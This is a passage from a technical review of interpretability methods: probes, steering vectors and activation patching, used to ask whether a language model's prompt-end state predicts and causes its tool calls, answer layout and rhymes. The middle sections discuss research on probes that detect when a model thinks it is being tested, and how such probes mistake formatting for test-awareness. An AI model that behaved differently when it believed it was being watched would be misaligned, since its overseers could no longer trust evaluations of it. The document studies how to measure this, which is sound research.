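It is less clear what the probes picked up. When2Call includes prompts with no tools, where a call would make little sense. The BFCL set contains both simple tasks that the available tool can solve and requests that none of the tools fit. In both datasets, a careful reader could often guess from the prompt what a competent model would do. So the state might contain only a judgement that the tool fits the request, and the model might choose to call it later.

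### Needing a tool and calling one

Several experiments separate these two things. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured need by having six models do tasks without tools and labelling the tasks a model failed as ones that needed a tool. They trained a linear probe on 900 tasks, using the concatenated vectors from all layers at the last prompt token. It predicted the labels of 2,250 other tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Some of this accuracy could come from the wording of the tasks, since the easy ones include 20 + 20 and the hard ones include multiplication with trillions. But among tasks of medium difficulty, where the wording is a weaker clue, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91.

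The models' tool calls matched their need for tools much less closely. With default instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could do without tools.

Cheng and colleagues compared when models need a tool with when they use one. They had each model attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if at least one attempt was wrong. They then checked whether the model used the tool when it was available. Need and use did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions.

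From their counts for arithmetic, one can work out how well perfect knowledge of need would predict a call:

| Model | Problems on which it called the tool | Accuracy of always predicting "no call" | Accuracy of predicting a call exactly when one is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 82% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 81% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 72% | 46% |

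In three of the four models, predicting a call exactly when a tool was needed would match the model's behavior worse than always predicting "no call". So a probe can be excellent at detecting when a tool is needed and nearly useless for predicting what the model will do.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the directions their probes found for need and for calls. In some models the two were fairly similar in the middle layers, but in the late layers at the last prompt token they were close to perpendicular. The disagreement in behaviour is the firmer finding, because probe directions can differ for technical reasons and two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

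The same distinction applies to layout. The kettle question suits numbered steps, and a probe might well detect that it asks for a procedure, but the model may still answer in two paragraphs. The labels have to come from the model's own answers, because a probe trained on the format that would suit each prompt best will learn to recognise that format, and its score will be little evidence of what the model chooses.

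Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran into this problem with the choice among several tools. They averaged the model's prompt-end states over a few example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. This often picked the tool that the dataset listed as correct. But a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector, did about as well from the request alone. The score could therefore reflect the meaning of the request rather than the tool the model was about to call.

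Wu and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the list of tools in the prompt. The request stays the same, but the model sometimes switches to another tool. A predictor that ignores the order of the list makes the same prediction for both orders, so it should match the answer given under the same order as often as the answer given under the other. In Gemma 3 4B, the reading from the last layer matched the same-order answer 172 times and the other-order answer 75 times. The counts were 76 each in Qwen 3 4B and 92 to 80 in Llama 3.1 8B, and neither met the standard the researchers had set in advance. No model met it in the middle layers they examined. Only Gemma therefore gave clear evidence of its own choice, and only in the last layer, just before the first token comes out.

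### Which layers and which models

Dong and colleagues found that the structural attributes were hard to predict from early layers, easiest from the middle ones, and somewhat harder from the last. The choice of animal or option was easiest to predict from late layers. The answer's correctness was about equally predictable from every layer after the first few.

Other studies agree about the early layers but not about the late ones. *How Much is Left?* tested each layer of Qwen3-4B with a probe that predicts the remaining length at every point in an answer. The error fell mostly in the middle third of the network and stayed level in the upper third. A probe on all the layers together did better than a probe on any single layer. Ashok and May also found that probes worked poorly on early layers, and whether middle or late layers were better depended on the dataset.

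A decline in the late layers would make sense for an attribute that doesn't affect the first token. If an answer will start with "Step" whether it has three steps or seven, the last layer can produce that token without any information about the number of steps. The same could be true of layout when the answer opens with "Here". Format is therefore worth looking for in the middle layers as well as the last, because a signal found only in the last layer may be a prediction of the next token.

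Probe accuracy also depends on the token's position. On one multiple-choice dataset, Ashok and May trained probes on successive tokens of the question. Probes on tokens in the first quarter did hardly better than chance. Accuracy then rose slowly and jumped at the end. This supports probing the state at the end of the prompt by default.

Larger models tend to be easier to predict, but only within a family. Dong and colleagues compared sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in four families of Llama and Qwen models. Within each family, the probes did better on the larger models, but a large model from one family did not always beat a small one from another. AUROC for tool need rises less steadily, from 0.89 in Qwen3-1.7B to 0.95 in the 4B model and 0.96 in the 14B, and is about 0.95 in the 32B. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and whether the trend continues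 at larger sizes is unknown.

### After the first word

Dong and colleagues applied their trained probes for the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer at evenly spaced points in each response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, whereas one might expect it to stay level if the model settled these attributes at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the model first represents the response in outline, then mainly represents the next few words, and finally has enough text behind it to make the outcome clear.

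A simpler possible explanation is that the probes failed in the middle of the response because the vectors there were unlike those in their training data. The probes had trained on states from the end of the prompt and from shortly before the key information, the two places where they did well.

This objection doesn't apply to Esakkiraja and colleagues, who trained a separate probe for each position and still saw AUROC dip at about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recover to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed in just over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome.

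Estimates of length also improve as the answer goes on, since some information becomes available only during writing. *How Much is Left?* compared making a new estimate at every token with counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. The new estimates were more accurate by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average error was 36.6 tokens with new estimates and 44.0 with the countdown. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, although the probe may have reacted to the word itself.

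Despite a dip in the middle, the model can still retrieve the information from earlier positions when a list marker or tool call is due.

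## Telling a format choice from the wording of the prompt

A request to "write a Python function that sorts dates" will nearly always get a code block, and a program that searches for the word "Python" would predict this well without looking inside the model. A probe that predicts the code block from the model's state at the end of the prompt may therefore have detected only the word, the topic or the kind of request. The same doubt applied to the probes that predict tool calls.

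The objection holds even when the prompt has no giveaway words, because the model's state at the end of the prompt is a fixed function of the prompt. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. They studied grammatical labels, but the argument also applies to layout.

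Simple predictors that use only the text can do nearly as well as a probe. In *How Much is Left?*, prompt length and word counts accounted for half of a probe's success at predicting response length. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares several well-known probing results with predictions made from the text alone. One of these results came from Chen and colleagues (2024), who used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted short sequences in the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents its users. A test of format probes would have the same defect if its prompts asked outright for tables and lists.

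### What the model has to compute

A model can only get its choice of layout from the prompt, so the choice should correlate with the wording. That correlation is no reason to think the model hasn't made a choice. Finding something in the model's state can also be informative even if it was already in the prompt. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. Similarly, if a network turns a rambling message about limescale into a vector from which one weighted sum gives "numbered steps", it has done most of the interpreting.

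Kazei (2026) makes a stronger version of this reply in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei asked three small chat models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ended. A model that lacks the answer can refuse or give a confident wrong answer. Kazei argues that the model must encode which it will do, because the model itself determines this. The model need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends partly on the world.

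The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the argument. Kazei compared linear probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt with four predictors that used only word counts or known properties of the question, such as its length, subject and intended difficulty. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of the four at telling refusals from wrong answers, but only 2.4 points more accurate at predicting correct answers, which is within the noise. The lead for refusals was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, also within the noise.

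Kazei's argument should also apply to layout, since layout is the model's own decision too. But the model only has to encode the decision by the time it acts on it, which may be later than the end of the prompt. Qwen's refusals nearly all began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the model had to separate them from other answers at the first token. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", so the probe had largely found the coming opener. An answer about a kettle may open with only "Here", and the model may not need to have chosen a layout by then.

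Prompts are informative when their wording suggests the wrong format. "What does 'list price' mean?" contains the word "list" but will probably get a paragraph, while "How do I set a table for six?" calls for steps. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes in this way, though they predict which capabilities a request calls for rather than the format of the answer. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading words, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% each for word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings.

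That is good evidence that the probes found more than surface wording. But the capabilities a request calls for, such as tool use, are a property of the request and not the model's choice. To isolate the choice, one can give the same prompts to two models that choose differently. Kazei's Llama model refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed, while Qwen refused only about a third. Chat models also differ in their formatting habits, so one could give the same open-ended prompts to models A and B and use A's prompt-end states to predict the layouts of both. If A's states improve on predictions from the prompt text as much for B's layouts as for A's, the probe is probably detecting properties of the request. A clearly larger improvement for A's layouts would be evidence that it detects A's choice.

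### The prompt has a layout too

People who paste in code often want code back, and someone who sends bulleted notes may get a bulleted answer. A probe that seems to predict the layout of the answer may therefore be detecting the layout of the prompt, which is already in the model's input and involves no choice by the model.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this kind of mistake in probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test. Researchers commonly train such probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question above four lettered options, and user messages don't, so a probe could learn to detect the layout rather than whether the prompt is a test. Devbunova trained a probe this way on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after matching the two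 sets of prompts for length. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user messages as tests.

Devbunova then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite user messages as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. So the probe had mostly learned to recognize the format of benchmark questions.

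A second probe did much better, misclassifying only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Its training data included ordinary requests in benchmark layout and test material in conversational form, so layout no longer predicted the label. However, the conversational test material came from a separate dataset of dialogues and was shorter than the user messages, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than to detect testing itself.

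Layout studies can use a similar remedy. Someone can ask how to descale a kettle or why limescale builds up in one, and can put each question either in a plain sentence or under bulleted notes on what they have already tried. The "how" question will probably get steps and the "why" question prose, with or without the notes. With enough pairs like these, bullets in the prompt stop predicting the layout of the answer.

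### When one dataset supplies each label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three datasets: logic problems for deduction, science questions for induction, and problems in which the model picks the better explanation of two observations for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

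The researchers then used a linear regression to predict each vector h from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction:

r = h − ĥ(source, options, length)

A probe trained on what was left, r, was right about 33.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the original probe had detected only the format of the tasks.

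The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so subtracting the effect of the source also subtracts the average difference between the types. If all classes have the same average vector, the best-fitting logistic regression predicts the same odds for every example. The probe would therefore have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B represented the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this subtraction may remove genuine signal. Their result does show that the 100% score was not evidence of distinct types of reasoning, since a probe that only recognised the dataset would have scored the same.

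If all the numbered answers come from a collection of how-to questions and all the prose answers from a collection of essay questions, no later calculation can separate the effect of layout from the effect of source. Every source has to include prompts that lead to different layouts.

Subtraction works better for a property that only partly overlaps with the label, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program it writes will pass its tests. It first fits a regression on the training data alone and uses it to subtract the part of each of the state's 2,560 numbers that prompt length can predict. It also reports how well prompt length alone predicts whether the program will pass.

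### One contrast in many wordings

A difference of means can confuse a prompt's wording with the format choice, even if both prompts in every pair have the same topic. Suppose a researcher takes 200 questions, adds "Answer in numbered steps" to one copy of each and "Answer in a paragraph" to the other, and subtracts one group's average state from the other's. Every pair contains the same two instructions, so the resulting direction may represent their wording more than the choice between numbered steps and prose.

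Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much directions meant to detect tests depend on the prompt's wording. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, wrapped them around identical task text, and built 36 directions from the combinations in each of ten models. Directions built from the same wording but separate halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the wording differed, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Collecting more items would make a direction look extremely reliable without reducing its dependence on the wording.

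A similarity of 0.37 is still well above what unrelated directions would have in thousands of dimensions. Noël estimated that 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wordings and that nearly all of the rest was specific to individual wordings. The differences between wordings were large enough to reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which pair of wordings Noël used.

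Under favourable assumptions, a study would need about nine wordings to compare models reliably. The number for layout may be different, but one pair of instructions is clearly too few. A direction for numbered steps should also work on requests that the researcher didn't use to build it, such as "take me through it one stage at a time". To study the model's free choices, it is better to leave out format instructions and sort the prompts by the layouts the model chose.

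### Random labels and stronger readers

A probe may also learn associations that have nothing to do with what the language model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

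selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so it could learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones.

Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. This simpler version is less useful for layout because each prompt usually occurs only once, so a probe can't carry random labels over from old prompts to new ones and should score at chance. If it scores higher, either the procedure is flawed or chance is higher than it looks. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained probes to identify which of five kinds of help a conversation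 called for. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.20, but probes with shuffled labels reached about 0.29, so probes with the real labels had to beat that higher score.

A closer equivalent of the original control would assign each topic a random format label, such as "table" for every cooking prompt and "code block" for every legal one. A probe that predicts these labels correctly on new prompts must be recognising the topic. Its accuracy indicates how well a probe could predict the model's formats from topic alone if they happened to follow topic.

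None of this answers the objection about wording. A probe that only detects "Python" would pass with high selectivity, because "Python" does predict code blocks. Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind selectivity. They argue that learning a task is no different from extracting it from a representation, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. Either way, the second premise depends on a comparison with the text.

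The value of the comparison depends on how good the text predictor is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer will be correct from its states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Predicting from the states gave an AUROC 0.118 higher than predicting from word counts in the same text. But a language model fine-tuned to read that text was a stronger baseline than word counts, and across questions the states didn't outperform every text-reading model. A study of layout should therefore include, as a text baseline, a fine-tuned language model much smaller than the model under study.

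A probe on the state alone can score lower than word counts even when the state adds information. Suppose word counts catch every explicit request for a table, while the state makes only the implied requests easy to extract. Implied requests are rarer, so the state probe would score lower, and the state would seem to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by training one probe on the baseline features and another on the same features plus the state, then taking the difference between their scores. They found that some information about parts of speech lasted into deeper layers of the language model RoBERTa than subtracting the baseline score from the state-only score had suggested. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and fits every step on the training data alone, including the vocabulary for the word counts.

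### New topics and new layers

Testing on unfamiliar topics makes it harder for a text baseline to succeed by associating words with labels. Garg demonstrates this with the probes of Marks and Tegmark (2023), which predict whether a statement is true. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a predictor that used only short sequences of letters and words scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a good probe score on those statements is weak evidence that the probe detects more than wording. After training on the number statements, the text predictor scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, about chance, while the probes still reached 0.97.

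For layout, one could train a probe on prompts about cooking and history and test it on prompts about law and gardening. If the probe still outperforms the baseline, it has found something the topics share. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on three-line conversations was near chance on full-length ones, although probes trained on the full-length conversations showed much the same overall pattern. The information was present in both cases, but apparently in a different form.

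Choosing the layer on the test data can also inflate a score. Noël measured this inflation by randomly shuffling the labels that give a direction its meaning. With shuffled labels, the best layer's score, measured as its distance from chance, was still 70% to 116% of the value an earlier study had published for the same model.

Mendi and Bent combined most of these controls, and their results depended heavily on the model. They used Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should join a group conversation or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, a probe on its state before the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a text baseline. Without that baseline, 0.664 might have been mistaken for a sign of a weak early decision. By the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version to give its decision immediately as a single token.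 For that version, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline.

### An experiment on layout

A direct test of the second premise could start with 1,000 questions from ten topics, with no question naming a format. Each topic needs procedures, comparisons, explanations and requests for code, plus some questions with misleading words such as "list price". Each question appears in five wordings, one of them with pasted notes or code, for a total of 5,000 prompts. If a language model writes the wordings, people should check them. In Devbunova's study, the rewritten prompts at first contained stray material such as filled-in answers. After this was removed, the share that the probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

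The chat model answers every prompt 20 times at its usual sampling settings, and a rule-based checker labels the layout of each answer. One answer per prompt provides the label for training and testing, and the other 19 are used to estimate the resampling ceiling.

Six topics go into training, two into validation and two into the test, and all five wordings of a question stay in the same split. The topics rotate so that each serves as a test topic once. The text baselines are word counts, sentence embeddings, a small fine-tuned language model, and a list of known properties such as the prompt's length and its own layout. With conflicting instructions, the list would also include which one came last. The validation topics determine which text baseline is strongest and which layer and penalty the linear probe uses. Another probe uses both the text features and the model's state. A second chat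 model answers the same prompts, to check whether the first model's states predict its own layouts better than they predict the second model's.

Suppose that on 1,000 test prompts the best text baseline has an accuracy of 0.84, the probe 0.90, and the resampling ceiling is 0.93. These numbers are invented. Garg's formula divides the probe's lead over the text by the largest lead that was possible:

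(probe − text) / (ceiling − text) = (0.90 − 0.84) / (0.93 − 0.84) = 0.06 / 0.09 ≈ 0.67

The probe thus recovers two thirds of what the text baseline misses. This fraction is more informative than the 0.90 alone, but it is sensitive to small errors in the other two numbers.

| Assumption | Text | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 67% |
| A better text reader | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 40% |
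| A ceiling estimate that is 0.02 lower | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 86% |
| No ceiling estimate, so a ceiling of 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 38% |

Garg sets the ceiling to 1 where it is unknown, because this can only make the share smaller. Estimates of the ceiling made by splitting each prompt's samples tend to be slightly low, which makes the share look larger.

The probe's lead is also subject to sampling error. Suppose the probe is right and the text baseline wrong on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, and the reverse is true on 40. The lead of 0.06 then has a standard error of about 0.012, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.08. With the gap fixed at 0.09, the share could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The true uncertainty is greater, because five wordings of the same question aren't five independent tests.

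Even a reliable figure of two thirds would mean little if the model's states predicted format better than the text baselines only for answers that open with a formatting token. If the states also do better for answers that open with ordinary words, and predict the model's own layouts better than another model's, they contain information about this model's choice that the text baselines lack. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information to produce the layout.

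## Does the state at the end of the prompt cause the format?

To test whether the model's state at the end of the prompt causes the layout, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the layout changes. The early experiments that changed layouts from inside a model used steering, which also altered many other states.

### A vector for bulleted lists

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built vectors for formatting instructions. They wrote each request in two versions. One was plain, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other added an instruction, such as an order to answer in valid JSON. They recorded the prompt-end state for both versions. For each instruction and layer, they took the difference of means and scaled it to length one, which gave a direction u. In a new run,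 they moved each vector h along u by an amount c:

h → h + cu, where c = z̄ − h · u

The number z̄ is the average score along u of the prompts with the instruction. Since u has length one, the moved vector always scores z̄. If z̄ is 12, a vector that scores 3 moves forward by 9, and one that scores 14 moves back by 2.

Stolfo and colleagues did this at one layer and at every token position, because models tend to follow an instruction less closely as they write. They also multiplied each vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it favours. In Phi-3, the bullet-list vector favoured asterisks and bullet symbols, and the JSON vector favoured brackets and the word "json". So the bullet-list vector may work partly by directly making those symbols more likely, rather than by changing the model's choice of format.

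They tested the vectors on four small chat models with 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. When the prompt contained no written instruction, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% of the time with it. When the prompt contained the instruction, they complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering clearly improved compliance in two of the four models.

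These averages include instructions that have little to do with layout, such as avoiding commas or answering in Urdu. For individual formats, the best guide is which models the researchers chose to steer. They tried a range of layers on separate prompts and left a model unsteered if no layer improved compliance without damaging the text.

| Instruction | Models steered without a written instruction | Models steered with one |
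|---|---|---|
| A given number of bullets | all four | Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Highlighted passages | all four | Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| JSON | Mistral 7B | Phi-3, both Gemma 2 models |
| Labelled sections | none | Phi-3, both Gemma 2 models |

Steering alone was enough to affect bullets and highlighting, but it affected sections only when the prompt also included the instruction to use them. The choice of layer relied on just eight prompts per instruction, so a model's absence from the table is weak evidence. The bullet instruction also requires an exact number of bullets, which an average over many prompts can't specify, so a steered answer could be a good list and still fail.

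Stolfo and colleagues also found that a vector taken from the end of the prompt can represent what an instruction mentions rather than what the model will do. Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. To suppress the word, they had to build a vector from instructions to include it and then subtract that vector. A vector built from "don't use bullet points" might likewise promote bullets.

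### Where to take a vector and where to add it

Later work supports taking vectors from the end of the prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of steering vectors in three chat models. The vectors had to make a model mention a subject such as cats, adopt a style such as heavy use of emoji, refuse, or write readable nonsense. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour.

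Their explanation is that the moment when a model is about to do something yields a more useful vector than text it has already written. They improved the vectors further by subtracting the state for the same final question and answer opening without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, simple averages then succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 60% when they subtracted ordinary contrasting examples. All these scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths. None of the tasks involved lists or code blocks, and the emoji style is the closest to a layout.

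Even if a position is a good place to find a vector, the model may use that vector somewhere else. Ye and colleagues added their vectors only while the model was writing, so the vectors changed its behaviour without changing its state at the end of the prompt.

Stolfo and colleagues steered at every position, which doesn't isolate the effect of that state either. Suppose a model normally starts a line with a bullet 5% of the time, and steering raises this to 60% at every line. A ten-line answer will then almost certainly contain bullets, even if nothing at the end of the prompt favoured a list. Successful steering also shows only that the vector can produce bullets, and the model may normally produce them through a different mechanism.

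### Changing only the last state

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a narrower method that would suit tests of format. It builds a vector from questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, then adds it only at the last prompt token. The vector can still affect later tokens, because they attend to the altered position. The paper uses a separate set of questions to choose the layer and strength.

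A vector that works when added at every token may fail at the last prompt token alone just because it is too weak there. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest strengths used for the Llama model were 3 for every token, 5 for all prompt tokens and 80 for the last prompt token alone. A much stronger vector could work, but it might also create a state that never occurs in an ordinary run.

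*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering at the start, often at a single token, keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. It leaves open how the effect lasts. The altered state may keep influencing later tokens, or it may only change the first few words, which then influence the rest. Only the first explanation would mean that a layout choice in the state at the end of the prompt persists.

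Activation patching avoids the problem of strength by copying a state from a real run. For layout, it would work like this:

1. Run a donor prompt that usually leads to numbered steps, and save its prompt-end vectors at every layer.
2. Run a recipient prompt that usually leads to prose, and replace its prompt-end vectors with the saved ones.
3. Let the model write an answer without further changes.
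4. Label the layout, and compare the share of numbered answers with and without the replacement.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) scores patches in much this way, by running the official IFEval checker on each regenerated answer.

The copy has to cover every layer, because if it covers only layer 10, the layers above it can attend to the recipient prompt again and recover the original format. But copying the last layer also gives the recipient the donor's probabilities for the first token. If the donor prompt makes "Here" likely, the answer will probably open with "Here", and the model may then write steps because of that word alone.

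Experiments on other tasks have given conflicting results about how much the last position matters. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a trained prefix before a logic problem to change a model's verdict, then copies in vectors from a run without the prefix. In 24 cases with Gemma, copying one layer's vectors for all the prompt tokens undid 79% of the change, while copying only the vector at the answer token undid about 1%. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that the final position was the most sensitive to patching, especially in the middle-to-late layers. Some patches made Llama 3.1 8B write out its full reasoning. However, the paper's main measure was the probability of the original answer token, and patching a late layer at the final position is almost certain to affect the next token. That is an easier test than whether the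 patch can affect a list that starts ten tokens later.

### What counts as planning a word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the strictest definition of planning. Under this definition, a model plans a word or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write the word later than the next token (forward planning) and to write earlier text that suits the word (backward planning). For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" may represent "accountant" before writing it. If that representation causes the model to write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant", the model has planned the word.

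They applied the first condition to the story task of Dong and colleagues, in which a model adds a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama 3 8B, they could again predict the animal from the state at the end of the prompt, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here averaged over the four most common animals) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced that state, at every layer, with the one from a donor prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the new story contained the donor's animal less than 10% of the time. In most cases the animal didn't change, even though the first word of the sentence now came from the donor.

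This is a clear case of information that a probe can read but that has little causal effect where the probe reads it. The prompt-end state may still matter, because the rest of the recipient prompt was still there and may have outweighed the patch. The state might also influence the animal in combination with states at other positions. But if layouts behaved like these animals, the third premise would fail for most answers.

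Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over a very short distance. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that split the output of each MLP into features, most of which stand for a single concept. The largest model they analysed in this way, Qwen3-14B, used "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 0.6B and 1.7B versions always used "a", and the 4B and 8B versions were in between. When the researchers set features such as "accountant" to zero, the models got fewer of the "an" cases right. Multiplying the features by five corrected many of the failures, including in the 4B and 8B models. Changing random features in the same way did not bring this improvement.

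The features seem to work through other features. When the researchers amplified them but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker. The "accountant" feature apparently acts on features that promote the article, so the model does more than raise the score of a word associated with "accountant".

The results were weaker over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet, suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified those for another. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, a respectable rate given that even the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without interference. This is evidence of forward planning, but the models showed little backward planning, in which the words before the rhyme adapt to it. They were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the altered line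 than from the original one.

In ordinary prose, amplifying a feature for a word sometimes changed the words before it. For example, amplifying the feature for "dream" could produce "a recurring dream". This was more common in larger models, but few outputs both made sense and contained the word with a proper lead-up.

### Where a model keeps its plan

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked which token position holds the information about a rhyme. In their example, the first line ends in "fright", followed by a line break. The line break is the same every time, like the last token of a chat template. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme.

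They then changed "fright" to "fear" in a second version of the prompt and copied states from that version into the first. They did this with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. The table gives the share of answers that used the second version's rhyme when the researchers copied the states from every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word of the line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
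| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which the line break had a strong effect. The others evidently used the rhyming word itself when the rhyme was due. In Gemma, copying a single layer worked at the last word in the early layers, but at the line break from about layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, accounted for most of this transfer.

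In the pairs that Ma and Rui print, both versions also contain the same first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch couldn't work by changing those words. This makes the result for Gemma stronger evidence of a lasting influence than a result from a patch that also replaces the first word. But there were only five pairs of prompts, and the estimate for the best single layer was 63%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%.

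Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and showed no effect. A test of layout would need to cover several model families and patch both the last token and the positions of words that suggest a format, such as "how do I". If patching those words changes the layout and patching the last token doesn't, the model chooses the layout from the question when the layout is needed.

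### From a planned word to a planned layout

Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions can apply to layout. Forward planning would mean that a representation of "numbered steps" causes the model to write "1." several tokens later. Backward planning would mean that the same representation also shapes the lead-in, for example by making the model write "To descale a kettle, follow these steps:" instead of "Descaling a kettle is easy with vinegar.", which doesn't set up a list.

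Their test for couplets could check the second condition. A researcher would steer a model at the end of the prompt towards numbered steps, keep the lead-in it writes, and give that lead-in to the model without steering. If steps are then more likely than after the lead-in the model writes without steering, the steering has changed the lead-in to suit a list.

Planning could be easier or harder to find in layout than in rhyme. A rhyme depends on one earlier word, while a layout may depend on the verb in the question, a line in the system prompt and the model's own habits. The relevant information could be spread over many positions, so patching any one of them might have little effect. But lists are far more common than couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn to plan on tasks that are frequent and important in training. A model that doesn't plan rhymes might therefore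 still plan lists.

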